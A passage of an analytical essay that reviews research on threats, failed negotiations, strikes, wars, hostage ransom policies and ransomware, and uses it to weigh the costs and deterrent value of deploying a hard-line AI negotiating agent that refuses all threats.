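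Surprisingly, the stronger threateners did worse. Sechser suggests that a powerful threatener gives its target more reason to protect its reputation by standing firm. Another possible explanation is selection. A weak state that knows it will lose may give way before anyone makes an explicit demand, so its surrender never enters the data. The strong threatener's recorded cases would then be mostly those in which the target had some special reason to resist.

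Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear threats. They argue that nuclear capabilities should affect the outcome of a crisis when the two sides did not take them into account before entering it. They put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30 percent, well above the 18 percent in the table, though the two figures cover different sets of cases.

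Other collections distort the rate in different ways. Two widely used datasets list armed disputes and international crises, so they may miss threats that work immediately or that the target ignores. An older collection by Petersen makes refusal look more dangerous than it is, because it treats every war between states as a failed threat. It includes the 1973 attack on Israel, although Egypt and Syria had made no demand beforehand.

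The effect of a show of force is also open to dispute. A state that doesn't intend to fight has little reason to pay for a mobilisation. Many of the 42 failures without one may therefore have been bluffs. But *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, which used more than 124,000 archival documents to list American presidents' threats and mobilisations since 1970, casts doubt on the theory that costly signals make threats work, and on whether reputation does.

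### Sanctions and strikes

*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) updated TIES, a dataset that separates threats of economic sanctions from their execution. According to Morgan and Bapat, the new version marks which cases involved a threat and gives the date the sanctions began.

Some governments impose sanctions without warning, and some targets yield to threats, so the share of all cases that end in sanctions can differ from the share of refusals that do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains 100 cases. In 20 of them, a government imposes sanctions without a threat. In the other 80, a government makes a threat, 30 targets yield and 50 refuse, and 25 of the refusals lead to sanctions. Sanctions then occur in 45 percent of all cases and follow 31 percent of threats and 50 percent of refusals. The owner of a hard-line agent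 needs the rate for refusals.

The threat of a strike often goes unspoken, but the employer knows that the union may walk out if the talks go badly. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy examined about 5,000 contract negotiations covering large groups of private-sector workers in the United States from 1970 to 1989. Roughly one in ten led to a strike. In nearly half, the old contract expired and the employees kept working under its terms while the talks continued.

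The one-in-ten figure is the share of all negotiations, not just refusals, that ended in a strike. In the loss formulas, this share is *a* × *r* × *e*, so *e* must be at least 10 percent and could be much higher. For instance, if employers flatly refused the union's demand in a third of negotiations, and all the strikes came from those negotiations, *e* would be 30 percent. Many contracts expired without a strike, which suggests that unions often don't act on a refusal right away.

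John Kennan and Robert Wilson compared records like these with models in which the employer knows more than the union about how profitable the firm is. In these models, a profitable firm loses a lot from a strike and settles early at a high wage, while a struggling firm endures a longer strike to get a lower wage. If so, longer strikes should end in lower wages. David Card found little sign of this pattern in Canadian contracts, so private information about profits may not be the main cause of strikes.

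### Haggling on eBay

In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million eBay listings on which buyers and sellers could exchange offers. A third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement, the outcome theory predicts when both sides have all the relevant information. Most of the rest ended in a later agreement or no agreement.

A failed exchange counts as an impasse here only if some price would have suited both sides. In the double auction, 72 percent of pairs fail to trade, but only 22 percent of all pairs miss a sale that would have benefited both. Fewer than a third of the failures are therefore impasses, and counting every failure as one would overstate the frequency of impasse in this case more than threefold.

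Even a real impasse on eBay may leave both sides little worse off, because the seller can wait for another buyer and the buyer can look for another seller. When a seller turns down a low offer, the negotiation ends automatically unless the buyer offers more, without anyone having to carry out a threat. A blackmailer who is refused, however, has to decide whether to go to the trouble of doing harm.

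### Why people's refusals are safer than a hard-line agent's

People tend to give in to threats they believe and resist those they think are empty. Research reviewed in *Using the Carrot as the Stick* similarly finds that governments are more likely to give in at the threat stage when the sanctions they face are credible and costly. Bluffs are therefore overrepresented among the refusals in any historical record.

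This effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 threateners would carry out their threats and the other 50 are bluffing. The target judges correctly which kind it faces 80 percent of the time.

| | Threat looks serious | Threat looks like a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener would carry it out | 40 | 10 |
| Threatener is bluffing | 10 | 40 |

If a person receives 100 threats, yields to the 50 that look serious and refuses the other 50, and the threatener carries out 10 of those 50, a researcher would record that 20 percent of refusals end in harm. A hard-line agent that refuses all 100 threats suffers harm from 50 of them, so its rate is 50 percent.

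In the opening illustration, where yielding costs the target 10, a refusal costs it 8 on average at the rate in human records but 20 at the hard-line agent's rate. An owner who took *e* from human records could conclude that refusing every threat costs less than yielding, when it costs twice as much. The gap also supports using an agent that refuses only the threats it disbelieves, provided that threateners can't learn to look serious.

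Missing records can instead make the rate look too high. If half of the refused bluffs go unrecorded, the researcher in the example sees 10 executed threats among 30 refusals and estimates the rate at 33 percent. The problem is probably worse for ransom demands and online extortion, because a target that ignores an empty threat has little reason to report it.

The rate also changes once threateners know about the agent's policy. Bluffers can expect to gain nothing from an agent that always refuses, so they have the most reason to stay away. Suppose that 50 of 100 threateners are bluffers, and that the policy deters 40 of them and 25 of the 50 serious threateners. The agent then faces 35 threats, and threateners carry out 25 of them. The chance that a refusal ends in harm rises from 50 to 71 percent, even though the number of threats carried out falls by half.

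## How much value breakdowns, strikes and wars destroy

When a refusal ends in harm, the value lost is the joint value of a settlement the parties could have reached, minus the joint value of what they ended up with. Dividing this loss by the amount they were bargaining over makes it possible to compare a failed car sale with a war. Most studies measure something easier, such as damage or lost output, which can be well above or below the value lost.

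Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike closes a factory for a month. The factory would normally have turned materials worth 60 into goods worth 100, so the country's output falls by 40. But the strikers can rest or repair their houses, which is worth 15 to them, so the lost production costs the company and its workers 25. Somebody also wrecks a machine worth 5. The physical damage is 5, the lost output is 40, and the lost surplus is 30 (25 from lost production plus 5 for the machine). If the two sides were arguing over a pay rise worth 10, the strike destroyed three times the amount in dispute.

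Whoever had won the argument over pay, the two sides together would have been 30 better off without the strike.

### Failed car sales

The best measurements come from American wholesale auctions, where car dealers buy used cars from each other and from rental companies and banks. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid falls short of it, the seller and that bidder can haggle. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 of these negotiations.

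A failed negotiation is a loss only if the car was worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and neither has any reason to reveal what it was worth to them. In *The losses from failed negotiations*, Larsen notes that nearly all empirical studies of bargaining avoid this problem by assuming that no possible gains from trade are lost. He instead used auction prices to estimate what cars were worth to buyers, and sellers' first responses to those prices to estimate what the cars were worth to sellers. A seller who accepts the auction price must value the car at no more than that, and one who walks away must value it at no less. Many sellers make a counteroffer instead, so his results are ranges.

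For cars sold by dealers, the average negotiation could have created between $2,442 and $5,045 of value. Buyers and sellers lost between $422 and $1,139 of it, or 17 to 23 percent, in haggling. For cars sold by large fleet and leasing companies, the loss was 12 to 20 percent. Larsen calls this a deadweight loss, since not even the auction house gets the money. He cites a similar figure, 14 percent, from a study of ransom negotiations with pirates.

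About 35 percent of the dealers' negotiations failed, and in roughly half to two-thirds of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Both that proportion and the value of the lost deals are higher than in the theoretical double auction, where mostly low-value deals fail. By Larsen's figures, between 21 and 26 percent of worthwhile deals failed, and they took almost as large a share of the gains with them. (His estimate of the loss includes a small allowance for the cost of haggling itself.)

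Private information alone explains little of this loss. Larsen calculated that the best possible procedure would lose only $9 to $59 per negotiation, even with both sides keeping their limits secret. The rest of the loss comes from the way people haggle, although he adds that much of it might disappear if they knew each other's limits.

Larsen also calculated what would happen if one side named a single price and the other could only accept or refuse. This is close to what a hard-line buying or selling agent does.

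| Cars sold by dealers | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling, as observed | $822–845 | $1,171–3,088 | 17–23% |
| Buyer names the only price | $1,416–3,962 | $360–370 | 14–27% |
| Seller names the only price | $474–649 | $1,870–4,349 | 1–4% |

The percentages in the last two rows follow from Larsen's totals. A firm seller would destroy much less value than ordinary haggling does, probably because buyers differ much less than sellers in how much they value a car, so a seller can guess what a buyer will pay and rarely asks for too much. A firm buyer has to guess the seller's limit, which is harder, and would destroy about as much value as haggling does.

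So firmness on one side need not be wasteful. But the calculation assumes that the firm side knows the market well enough to pick its best price, and that the other side accepts any deal that leaves it better off, which a second firm agent would not do.

The loss also depends on how buyers and sellers are matched. The auction selects the buyer who values the car most, so there is usually a lot to gain from a deal. Larsen estimated that if the seller haggled with a randomly chosen buyer, 39 to 45 percent of the possible gains would be lost. A purchasing agent that bargains with whoever contacts it is closer to random matching.

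### Strikes and the people outside them

A labour dispute can hurt people who had no say in it, whereas a failed car sale mostly hurts the buyer and seller. In the mid-1990s, workers at a Bridgestone/Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on a long strike, and the company hired replacements. The plant made many of the tyres in a later safety scandal, and some members of Congress, lawyers and reporters suspected the strike was to blame.

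In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (2004), Krueger and Mas tested this by comparing tyres made at Decatur during the dispute with tyres from other plants and with tyres Decatur made before and after it. Because older tyres have had more time to fail, they used records that separate failures by plant, year and age of tyre. They found that the tyres made during the dispute failed much more often and were some 15 times more likely to have led to a financial claim.

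*Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, lists the explanations offered at the time for the defects: untrained replacements, lax supervision, and fatigue from the 12-hour rotating shifts that Firestone introduced during the strike. Replacements alone don't explain the pattern. Krueger and Mas found that defects were especially common in early 1994, when Firestone was demanding wage concessions, and in late 1995 and early 1996, when many replacement and permanent workers were working side by side. An estimate of the dispute's cost based on days of work lost would leave out these defects.

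Loss formulas that cover only the threatener and the target also miss harm to third parties. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strike costs a company and its workers 8 in total and leads to faulty products that cost customers 12. Such a formula would count a loss of 8, but society loses 20. If the customers then win 5 in compensation, the company and its workers lose 13 and the customers lose 7, so the total is still 20. Compensation gives the company a reason to take more care next time, but it doesn't restore what the dispute destroyed. Adding the compensation to the customers' full 12 would count the same harm twice.

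The owner's results may be a poor measure of an agent that refuses to yield. A company could win a dispute, keep wages down and report a profit from refusing, while drivers suffered most of the harm.

### Wars

To measure what a war costs, researchers must estimate how the country would have fared without it. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 60 countries between 1870 and 2023 to compare each economy after the start of a war with its earlier trend. It measures a war's severity by its casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a percentage of the population of the country where the fighting took place.

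When casualties were 2 percent, about the average in their sample, output in that country fell by almost 10 percent within four years and was still about 5 percent below trend after eight. Recovery took about twelve years, although half of all wars last two years or less. If output moved steadily between those points, the total loss was about 60 percent of one year's output. Consumer prices also rose by about 20 percent. Countries that won a war on their own soil also suffered, but less than those that lost.

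In a discussion of the paper, Monteiro (2025) asked why the loss lasts so much longer than the fighting. Productivity recovers within about five years, but the stock of buildings and machines is still more than 4 percent smaller after eight. He suggests that lenders become cautious, foreign borrowing becomes more expensive, and a weak currency raises the price of imported equipment. He calculates that people must also be contributing about 5 percent less labour or skill, although the population has hardly shrunk. Some may have stopped working, emigrated or missed out on education.

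For wars between states, it is reasonable to treat most of the fall as an effect of the war. A war could break out because an economy was already in trouble, in which case part of the fall would have happened anyway. Federle and colleagues found signs of this in civil and colonial wars, which tend to follow slower growth and rising prices, but not in wars between states. Their results hardly changed when they kept only wars between states and dropped six in which leaders seemed to have short-term economic motives.

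The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated a somewhat smaller loss from conflicts since the Second World War. Its *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026) reports that output falls by about 3 percent at the start of a conflict and by about 7 percent within five years. In the chapter behind that summary, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) found that the loss remained after ten years and was typically larger than after a financial crisis or a severe natural disaster.

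The average fall in output depends heavily on which wars a study includes. Federle and colleagues put it at 30 percent in an earlier working paper on large wars between states, and at 20 percent in a 2024 draft on wars between states. Their published figure is almost 10 percent, but it also covers civil and colonial wars, which are usually less severe. An average dominated by civil wars is a poor estimate of what a refused ultimatum might cost.

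Lost output is also an imperfect measure of lost value. It leaves out deaths, and a tank counts as output just as a house does. Countries that fought only on foreign soil saw no fall in output on average, but their military spending rose by as much as 2.5 percent of output, so their people may have been considerably worse off than the output figures show.

To express the loss as a share of the stake, we would also need the monetary value of what the war was fought over, which Federle and colleagues do not estimate. If, for example, two states fought over a province worth 20 percent of one year's output, and the country where they fought lost 60 percent, the war would have destroyed three times the province's value, not counting deaths.

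These averages probably understate what a hard-line agent would lose, because the ordinary states in Fearon's model fight only the wars in which they lose less than they would by giving in. Strike records would have the same bias if the unions and companies with the most to lose settle early.

Countries outside a war also lose if they trade with the place where it is fought. Federle and colleagues estimated that output fell by about 2 percent in a country whose imports from the war zone had been worth 3 percent of its own output. Countries with no border and almost no trade with the war zone seemed largely unaffected.

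A war can reduce output more among a country's trading partners than in the country itself if their combined economy is much larger. Suppose a country with an output of 100 loses 10 in a war, and its trading partners, with a combined output of 1,000, each lose 2 percent because they relied on buying its goods. The partners lose 20 in total, which is two-thirds of the overall loss of 30.

### When a few conflicts do most of the damage

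The most severe wars raise the average casualty rate far above that of a typical war. Federle and colleagues recorded 225 cases in which a war between states began on a country's soil. Casualties averaged 3.5 percent of the population, but the median was only 0.26 percent. The less deadly half of the cases therefore contributed less than 4 percent of the sum of these percentages. The deadlier half contributed the rest, much of it from the two world wars.

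Output losses rise roughly in proportion to casualties. If this holds at every level of casualties, the median war between states lowers output by a little over 1 percent, and one with average casualties lowers it by about 17 percent. The estimate for the median war may be too low, because the IMF's economists found a loss of 7 percent even though most conflicts since 1945 have been minor.

To check that a few extreme cases did not produce their results, Federle and colleagues capped the casualty rates in their data at 10 percent and got similar results. This makes their estimate of how much output falls for a given number of casualties more reliable, but the average loss still depends on how often extreme cases occur.

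Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common way to describe one is a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*α*). The exponent *α* determines how much the largest events matter:

- If *α* is 2, an event ten times as large is a hundred times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size adds only a tenth as much to the average as the one before.
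- If *α* is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, and each tenfold increase adds the same amount.
- If *α* is 0.5, an event ten times as large is only about three times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds about three times as much as the one before.

When *α* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless losses have an upper limit. Real losses do, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. But the average then depends mostly on the size of the largest possible disaster, which may never have happened.

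Suppose the target loses 10 units of value in 99 of every 100 executed threats and 10,000 in the other one. The true average loss is about 110. A researcher who collects 50 executed threats has a 61 percent chance of seeing no disaster, and will then estimate the average at 10. One disaster in the sample raises the estimate to about 210, and more disasters raise it further, so no sample of 50 can give an estimate close to 110.

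| Executed threats in the sample | Chance that it contains no disaster |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 300 | 5% |

Fifty executed threats without a disaster are also weak evidence that disasters are very rare. If nearly 6 percent of executed threats were disasters, a sample of 50 would contain none one time in twenty. At that rate, the average loss would be about 590. The researcher therefore cannot rule out any average between 10 and 590, even assuming that each disaster destroys 10,000, a figure nobody would know in practice.

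The error can reverse the decision about whether to use a hard-line agent. In the opening illustration, the owner loses 10 per threat by yielding, and threateners carry out 60 percent of refused threats. If the owner estimates the harm from a carried-out threat at 10, refusing appears to lose only 6 per threat on average, so it seems worthwhile even if it deters nobody. But the true average harm is 110, so refusing loses an average of 66 per threat and is worthwhile only if it deters about 85 percent of threats.

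### Which losses carry over to AI agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their findings to software is an inference. The inference is safest for lost surplus. If a car is worth $3,000 more to the buyer than to the seller, a failed sale wastes $3,000 whether people or programs haggled. Programs can haggle at almost no cost and try again within seconds, which should reduce the loss from delay, but neither will help if each agent refuses every price the other would accept.

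Conflicts between AI agents should also harm bystanders, because the harm depends on what the conflict disrupts rather than on who is fighting. If two purchasing agents reach an impasse over a delivery of medicine, patients go without it. The mechanism may differ in part from the one at Decatur, since software doesn't tire on a 12-hour shift or resent a wage cut. But a company that loses access to a supplier's agent during a dispute might rush to replace it with an untested one, exposing its customers to a similar risk.

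A conflict between programs need not kill anyone. An owner can restore a deleted copy from a backup, and a fight that only wastes money leaves workers and machines intact. If Monteiro is right that missing equipment and lost labour hold back recovery from war, recovery should be faster in these cases. This advantage disappears when agents control weapons, power grids or hospitals, because people can then die as in any other conflict.

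Human wars can also end because the two sides learn from fighting, but this may not work with a hard-line agent. If two states fight because each is unsure of the other's strength, both may eventually learn enough from battles to agree on terms. AI agents might learn the same thing faster, or from a simulation without fighting. But learning ends a conflict only if the loser is willing to act on it, and an agent that refuses to yield whatever the consequences will keep refusing after it learns that it will lose.

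Suppose each week of conflict destroys 2 percent of the value at stake. If two flexible parties have a one-in-four chance each week of learning enough to settle, the conflict lasts four weeks on average and destroys 8 percent. If neither agent will settle and their owners step in only after 26 weeks, the conflict destroys 52 percent.

Running many copies of an agent may make the largest losses larger. If ten thousand copies are in unrelated disputes, their total loss is fairly predictable because good and bad outcomes tend to balance out. If one update makes them all refuse the same demand on the same day, the losses happen together. A developer that tests the agent only in small, separate disputes would not see this risk, just as a sample of 50 can miss a rare disaster.

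An owner can reduce this risk without knowing how likely a disaster is by limiting how much the agent can lose. In the example with executed threats, capping the worst harm at 1,000 instead of 10,000 would reduce the average harm from about 110 to about 20. The owner would then lose an average of 12 per threat by refusing, and refusing would be worthwhile if it deterred at least about 16 percent of threats.

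## Whether a policy of refusal reduces the number of threats

The opening illustration assumed that a firm agent receives one-fifth as many threats as a yielding one. To measure the real difference, a researcher would compare how often threateners approach two groups of targets that are equally rich, visible and exposed, one known to refuse and the other known to yield. The researcher would also need to know what happened to the targets that refused, because a policy can halve the number of threats and still do more harm than it prevents.

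Governments' policies on hostages differ enough to allow a rough test of whether refusal reduces threats, although nobody can run a controlled experiment. The United States and the United Kingdom say that they make no concessions to terrorist kidnappers, while several governments in continental Europe reportedly pay ransoms.

### Kidnappings by nationality

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by the Washington policy institute New America, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. France has a reputation for paying ransoms and Britain for refusing, yet kidnappers took only 4 percent fewer Britons than French citizens, from populations of about the same size. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its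 citizens taken hostage.

However, these figures count kidnappings rather than measure the rate of attempts. If, for example, 2,000 Britons and 1,000 French people had been working within reach of kidnappers, similar totals would mean the French faced about twice the risk. A few large incidents can also distort the totals. In another dataset, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, two incidents account for 77 Turkish hostages and one accounts for 22 Italian hostages.

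*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) covers a longer period. Jenkins, who has studied hostage negotiations since the 1970s, mostly at the RAND Corporation, found 356 kidnapped Americans in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The number of Americans kidnapped did not noticeably decline after the United States announced its policy in 1973. The database lists 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even though the records for 1993 are missing.

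With an average of eight cases a year, any effect is hard to detect. Even if the underlying rate never changed, about one year in five would have five or fewer cases by chance.

The United States is also a poor example of a target known to refuse. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. American families and companies have always been free to pay, and other governments have made concessions to free Americans. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most of those perpetrators were criminal gangs that wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from a government or a family. Other kidnappers want publicity or protection from bombing, which they get whether or not anyone pays.

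### An estimate of the effect

The best-known evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. Their statistical model treats the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate changed. They applied it to three groups of countries. Jenkins gives the share of cases in each group that ended in a concession:

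| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The Americans and the British form a single group in the model. (The ten paying countries include Canada and Switzerland, but most of them are also in the European Union, so the last two rows overlap.)

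Brandt and colleagues estimated that concessions to kidnappers led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group. For the whole period since 1978, the range was 26 to 57 percent.

If paying increases kidnappings by 87 percent, a country that pays suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 it would suffer by refusing. Refusal would therefore deter 87 out of 187, or 47 percent. At the low end of the same range, it would deter 39 percent. For the longer period, it would deter between 21 and 36 percent.

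In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler put the result more simply, saying that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one", because kidnappers take about one new hostage for each one it gets back. This is a different measure, and the total number of kidnappings it implies depends heavily on how often the government gives in. If the government gives in to a quarter of kidnappings, 100 initial kidnappings lead to a total of about 133, including those that follow from later concessions, and if it always gives in, the kidnappings continue indefinitely.

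There are several reasons to be cautious about the estimate. In the model, the increase comes after 2006 for European Union citizens and after 2008 for citizens of the ten paying countries. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda was kidnapping people in former French North Africa at that time, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The spread of groups that kidnap for money could also raise both the number of kidnappings and the number of concessions, even if neither caused the other.

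Kidnappers may also switch targets instead of giving up. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 kidnappings, then one stops paying and 30 of its kidnappings move to the other. The paying country now suffers 130, 86 percent more than the refusing country's 70, but the total hasn't changed. In Argentina in the 1970s, urban guerrillas similarly turned to companies when the government refused to make concessions, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. This displacement benefits an owner who only wants to protect one target, but it doesn't reduce the number of threats overall.

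However, the estimate may understate what a policy of consistent refusal would achieve. Cases involving the refusing countries still ended in concessions about 10 percent of the time, and those involving the paying countries only about 24 percent. The difference in how often a hard-line agent and an agent that always yields would concede is much larger.

However, the effect may not keep growing with the concession rate. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (Arin, Feess and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,435 events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Moderate rates of successful negotiation were followed by more terrorist attacks, but rates above about 20 percent tended to have the opposite effect. The study measured terrorism in general, so it doesn't directly contradict an estimate for kidnapping, but it does make extrapolating linearly from 24 percent to 100 percent risky.

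### What happens to the hostages

Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms fare much worse. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. The Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but none of its four American hostages there survived.

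Hatred of the United States, rather than its ransom policy, may explain part of the difference. Jenkins stresses that jihadists wanted revenge on a country that was fighting them. According to the West Point researchers, such groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of other Westerners. They killed 32 percent of their British hostages, but Britain both refuses to pay and was fighting in the same wars. France has a similar reputation among jihadists, yet they released many more of its citizens, which suggests that ransom policy matters too.

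France can be compared before and after 2010, when President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages in New America's data who died, 12 died after that change. But at least five of these deaths were connected with rescue attempts or threatened raids, so they are as much evidence of the danger of raids as of the effect of refusing to pay. France also kept paying ransoms in some cases.

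One can estimate from these figures how many lives the American policy has saved or lost. Suppose that for every 100 Americans taken under the present policy of refusal, 47 of whom die, kidnappers would take between 164 and 187 if the United States made concessions. If policy explains the whole difference between the 47 percent and 12 percent death rates, only 20 to 22 would die under concessions. If hatred explains it all, 77 to 88 would die. Refusal therefore saves lives unless policy explains more than about 52 to 62 percent of the difference.

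Nobody knows that share. The calculation also leaves out the suffering of hostages who survive and the victims of the kidnappers' later attacks funded by the ransom. Counting those later victims would strengthen the case for refusal.

### Why waves of kidnapping end

RAND's early studies compared three South American countries. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Uruguay refused to negotiate, and guerrillas killed an American adviser. Argentina's government also refused, but companies there paid ransoms. Kidnappings declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible. Brazil's escalating concessions suggest that giving in attracts more threats, but the later decline can't show that refusing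 stops them.

Italy tried to make refusal compulsory with a law of March 1991 that allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and the victim's close family so that they couldn't pay a ransom. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, shows that most of the decline in kidnappings came earlier. Kidnappings for ransom averaged 46 a year between 1974 and 1984 and about ten a year over the following decade, before largely disappearing. The law may have helped with this final decline, but Barbieri and Mete give more weight to electoral politics and the conduct of the police than to the law or the growing attraction of the drugs trade.

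Tougher laws can also make kidnappings deadlier. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015), a study of Italian cases from 1960 to 2012, found that deaths became more common after the penalty for kidnapping went up, because killing the hostage then added less to the sentence. The death rate fell once the penalty for murder increased. A government that bans ransoms and raises sentences at the same time could therefore mistake the effect of one measure for that of the other.

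Armed groups in Colombia kidnapped nearly 40,000 people over four decades. Many of these kidnappings enforced "taxes" the groups had already imposed, according to Danielle Gilbert's research, which Wyer summarises. Such a kidnapping carried out an earlier threat against someone who had not paid. A researcher who counted it as a new threat would conclude that refusal attracts threats.

### Ransomware

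Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. *What is Old is New Again*, by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, treats ransomware and kidnapping as versions of the same crime, but points out that a company's assets are never worth as much as a life. Refusing to pay should therefore be easier to sustain against ransomware than against kidnapping.

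Ransomware victims seem to refuse to pay much more often than they used to. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 25 percent in late 2024. Its clients are not a random sample, but government figures also suggest a recent fall in payments. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau counted about $1.1 billion in reported ransomware payments in 2023 and about $730 million in 2024.

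The share of ransomware victims who pay has fallen by two-thirds, but the number of attacks has not fallen similarly. The FBI received 2,047 complaints about ransomware in 2019 and 3,156 in 2024. The true increase could be smaller because more victims may be reporting attacks, but if refusing to pay strongly deterred attackers, such a large fall in the payment rate should have had some visible effect.

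The number of threats may not have fallen because threats cost so little to make. The automated blackmailer in the earlier example stops only when more than 98 percent of victims refuse, so a refusal rate of 75 percent would do little to deter it. Gangs also tend to break into whatever unprotected systems they find and learn afterwards who the victims are, so a single victim's policy has little chance of deterring them.

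Refusing a ransom demand can cost far more than the ransom. In 2019 attackers demanded about $76,000 from the city of Baltimore, which refused and estimated its losses at $18 million. Most of these losses did not, strictly speaking, result from a threat being carried out, because the attackers had already locked the files when they made the demand, and the city would have needed to rebuild many of its systems even if it had paid. Only the losses that payment would have avoided count toward *d*.

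Paying doesn't always prevent further threats. PowerSchool, an American company that keeps records for schools, paid a ransom after a data theft in December 2024. In May 2025 extortionists used the stolen data to threaten individual school districts.

Two American states have banned public bodies from paying ransoms. North Carolina's 2021 law covers state agencies and local governments and also forbids them to negotiate. Florida adopted a similar ban in 2022. Gangs have continued to attack public bodies there. In 2024 a group called RansomHub stole data from Florida's health department and published it after receiving no ransom. One case can't establish whether attacks have become rarer, but it shows that a legal ban on paying doesn't reliably prevent a gang from attacking or carrying out its threat.

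The British government announced in July 2025 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power and transport, extending a rule that already applied to central government departments. It argued that criminals would find these organisations less attractive targets if they couldn't pay. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban, but their support isn't evidence that it would reduce attacks. As in Argentina, the gangs could turn to private companies that remain free to pay.

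### Does standing firm once deter the next challenge?

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether a state that stands firm in one crisis faces fewer challenges later. Under the theory of reputation, it should, and many governments have gone to war partly for that reason.

Jonathan Mercer challenged this view in 1996, in a study of crises before the First World War. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. A threatener that meets a refusal may therefore conclude that the target is resolute, but one that wins a concession concludes only that the target had no choice. If Mercer is right, giving in once doesn't ruin a target's reputation with its adversary, though it would in Kreps and Wilson's model. He also doubted that leaders expect an opponent to behave in a new crisis as it did in the last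 one.

In 2005 Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from the crises of the 1930s and the later ones over Berlin and Cuba. The leaders he studied judged an opponent's threats by its current military power and its interests in the dispute, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that crises are the wrong cases for testing whether a reputation for firmness works, because if it does, most challengers stay away and no crisis occurs. They instead examined how often states faced new challenges, and found that states that had backed down in the past faced more than those that had stood firm. This is closer to the comparison that the owner of a hard-line agent needs, although states that back down may also be weaker in ways the data don't capture.

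Both sides may be partly right. A threatener could use potential targets' past behaviour to decide whom to challenge, then rely on power and interests once a crisis has begun. In that case, reputation would reduce the attempt rate but would help little against a threatener that has already made its demand.

### Is the deterrence large enough?

Brandt and colleagues' estimate is the most usable despite its weaknesses, because the studies that find no effect mostly compare totals without adjusting for exposure. If targets that pay receive 87 percent more threats, a figure from their 2001–2013 range, refusal benefits a target whenever its expected harm from refusing a threat is less than 1.87 times what it would pay by yielding. At the low end of the range, the limit is 1.64 times.

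In the opening illustration, the target expects to lose 24 by refusing and 10 by yielding, a ratio of 2.4, so the estimated deterrence is too weak to offset the difference. The table keeps the rate of attempts against the yielding agent at one half and applies the estimates to the rate for the firm agent.

| Extra threats against targets that pay | Threats that refusal deters | Firm agent's owner loses | Both parties together lose |
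|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| 64% | 39% | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 87% | 47% | 6.4 | 8.3 |

If an agent always yields, its owner loses 5 and the two parties together lose 0.5. Refusal would have to deter 58 percent of threats for the owner to gain, and even the highest estimate of deterrence is somewhat lower than that.

Refusal falls far short of breaking even when both parties' losses are counted. In the illustration, it would have to reduce threats by about 97 percent, which means paying targets would have to attract 31 times as many threats as firm ones. No study of kidnapping has found an effect close to that size. This result hardly depends on the invented numbers. If paying targets attract 87 percent more threats than firm ones, the two parties together gain from refusal only when the expected destruction from refusing is less than 87 percent of the cost of preparing a threat,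 which is rarely true of a serious threat. As with ScamCo, though, few people would want to count a kidnapper's losses.

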